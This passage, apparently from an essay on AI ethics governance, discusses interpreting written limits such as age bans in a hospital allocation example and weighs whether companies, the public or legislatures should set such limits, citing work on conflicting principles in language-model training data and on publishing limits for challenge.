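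Written limits need interpretation too. If David is worse off because he is 30 and Clara is 65, a ban on considering age might rule out the fact that gives him priority. Or it might only forbid treating age as a sign of a person's worth, and let the hospital consider how many years each has lived. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that such questions are common, citing evidence that principles conflict or fail to favour either answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train language models. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the annotators who resolve these conflicts to judges. It warns that they can quietly decide which principles come first while the published list of principles gives a false impression of ethical compliance. Razeghi adds that auditors should examine the answers a system gives in use, because a fixed set of test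 cases may miss important failures.

Philosophers have no special authority to set the limits, and a company that sets them for its own product has an interest in the result. The public could set them, but some of the limits exist to restrain the public. A legislature has a better claim, because it answers to voters and courts, and Germany's has already enacted a ban like the commission's. But legislatures can also write prejudice into law. Kazeev and Phan cite a count of 67 countries that criminalise consensual same-sex activity.

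Whichever authority is chosen, its decisions still need to be criticised. Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing each version of their floor with the reasons for it, and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. A hospital could do the same with its limits, and should set them before it sees the survey results so that nobody can adjust the range to get a preferred answer. It should also check how often the limits would decide a case whatever the survey found. If it had allowed only weights from 1 to 1.5, it would have to justify that range to David, because no survey result could have got him the device.
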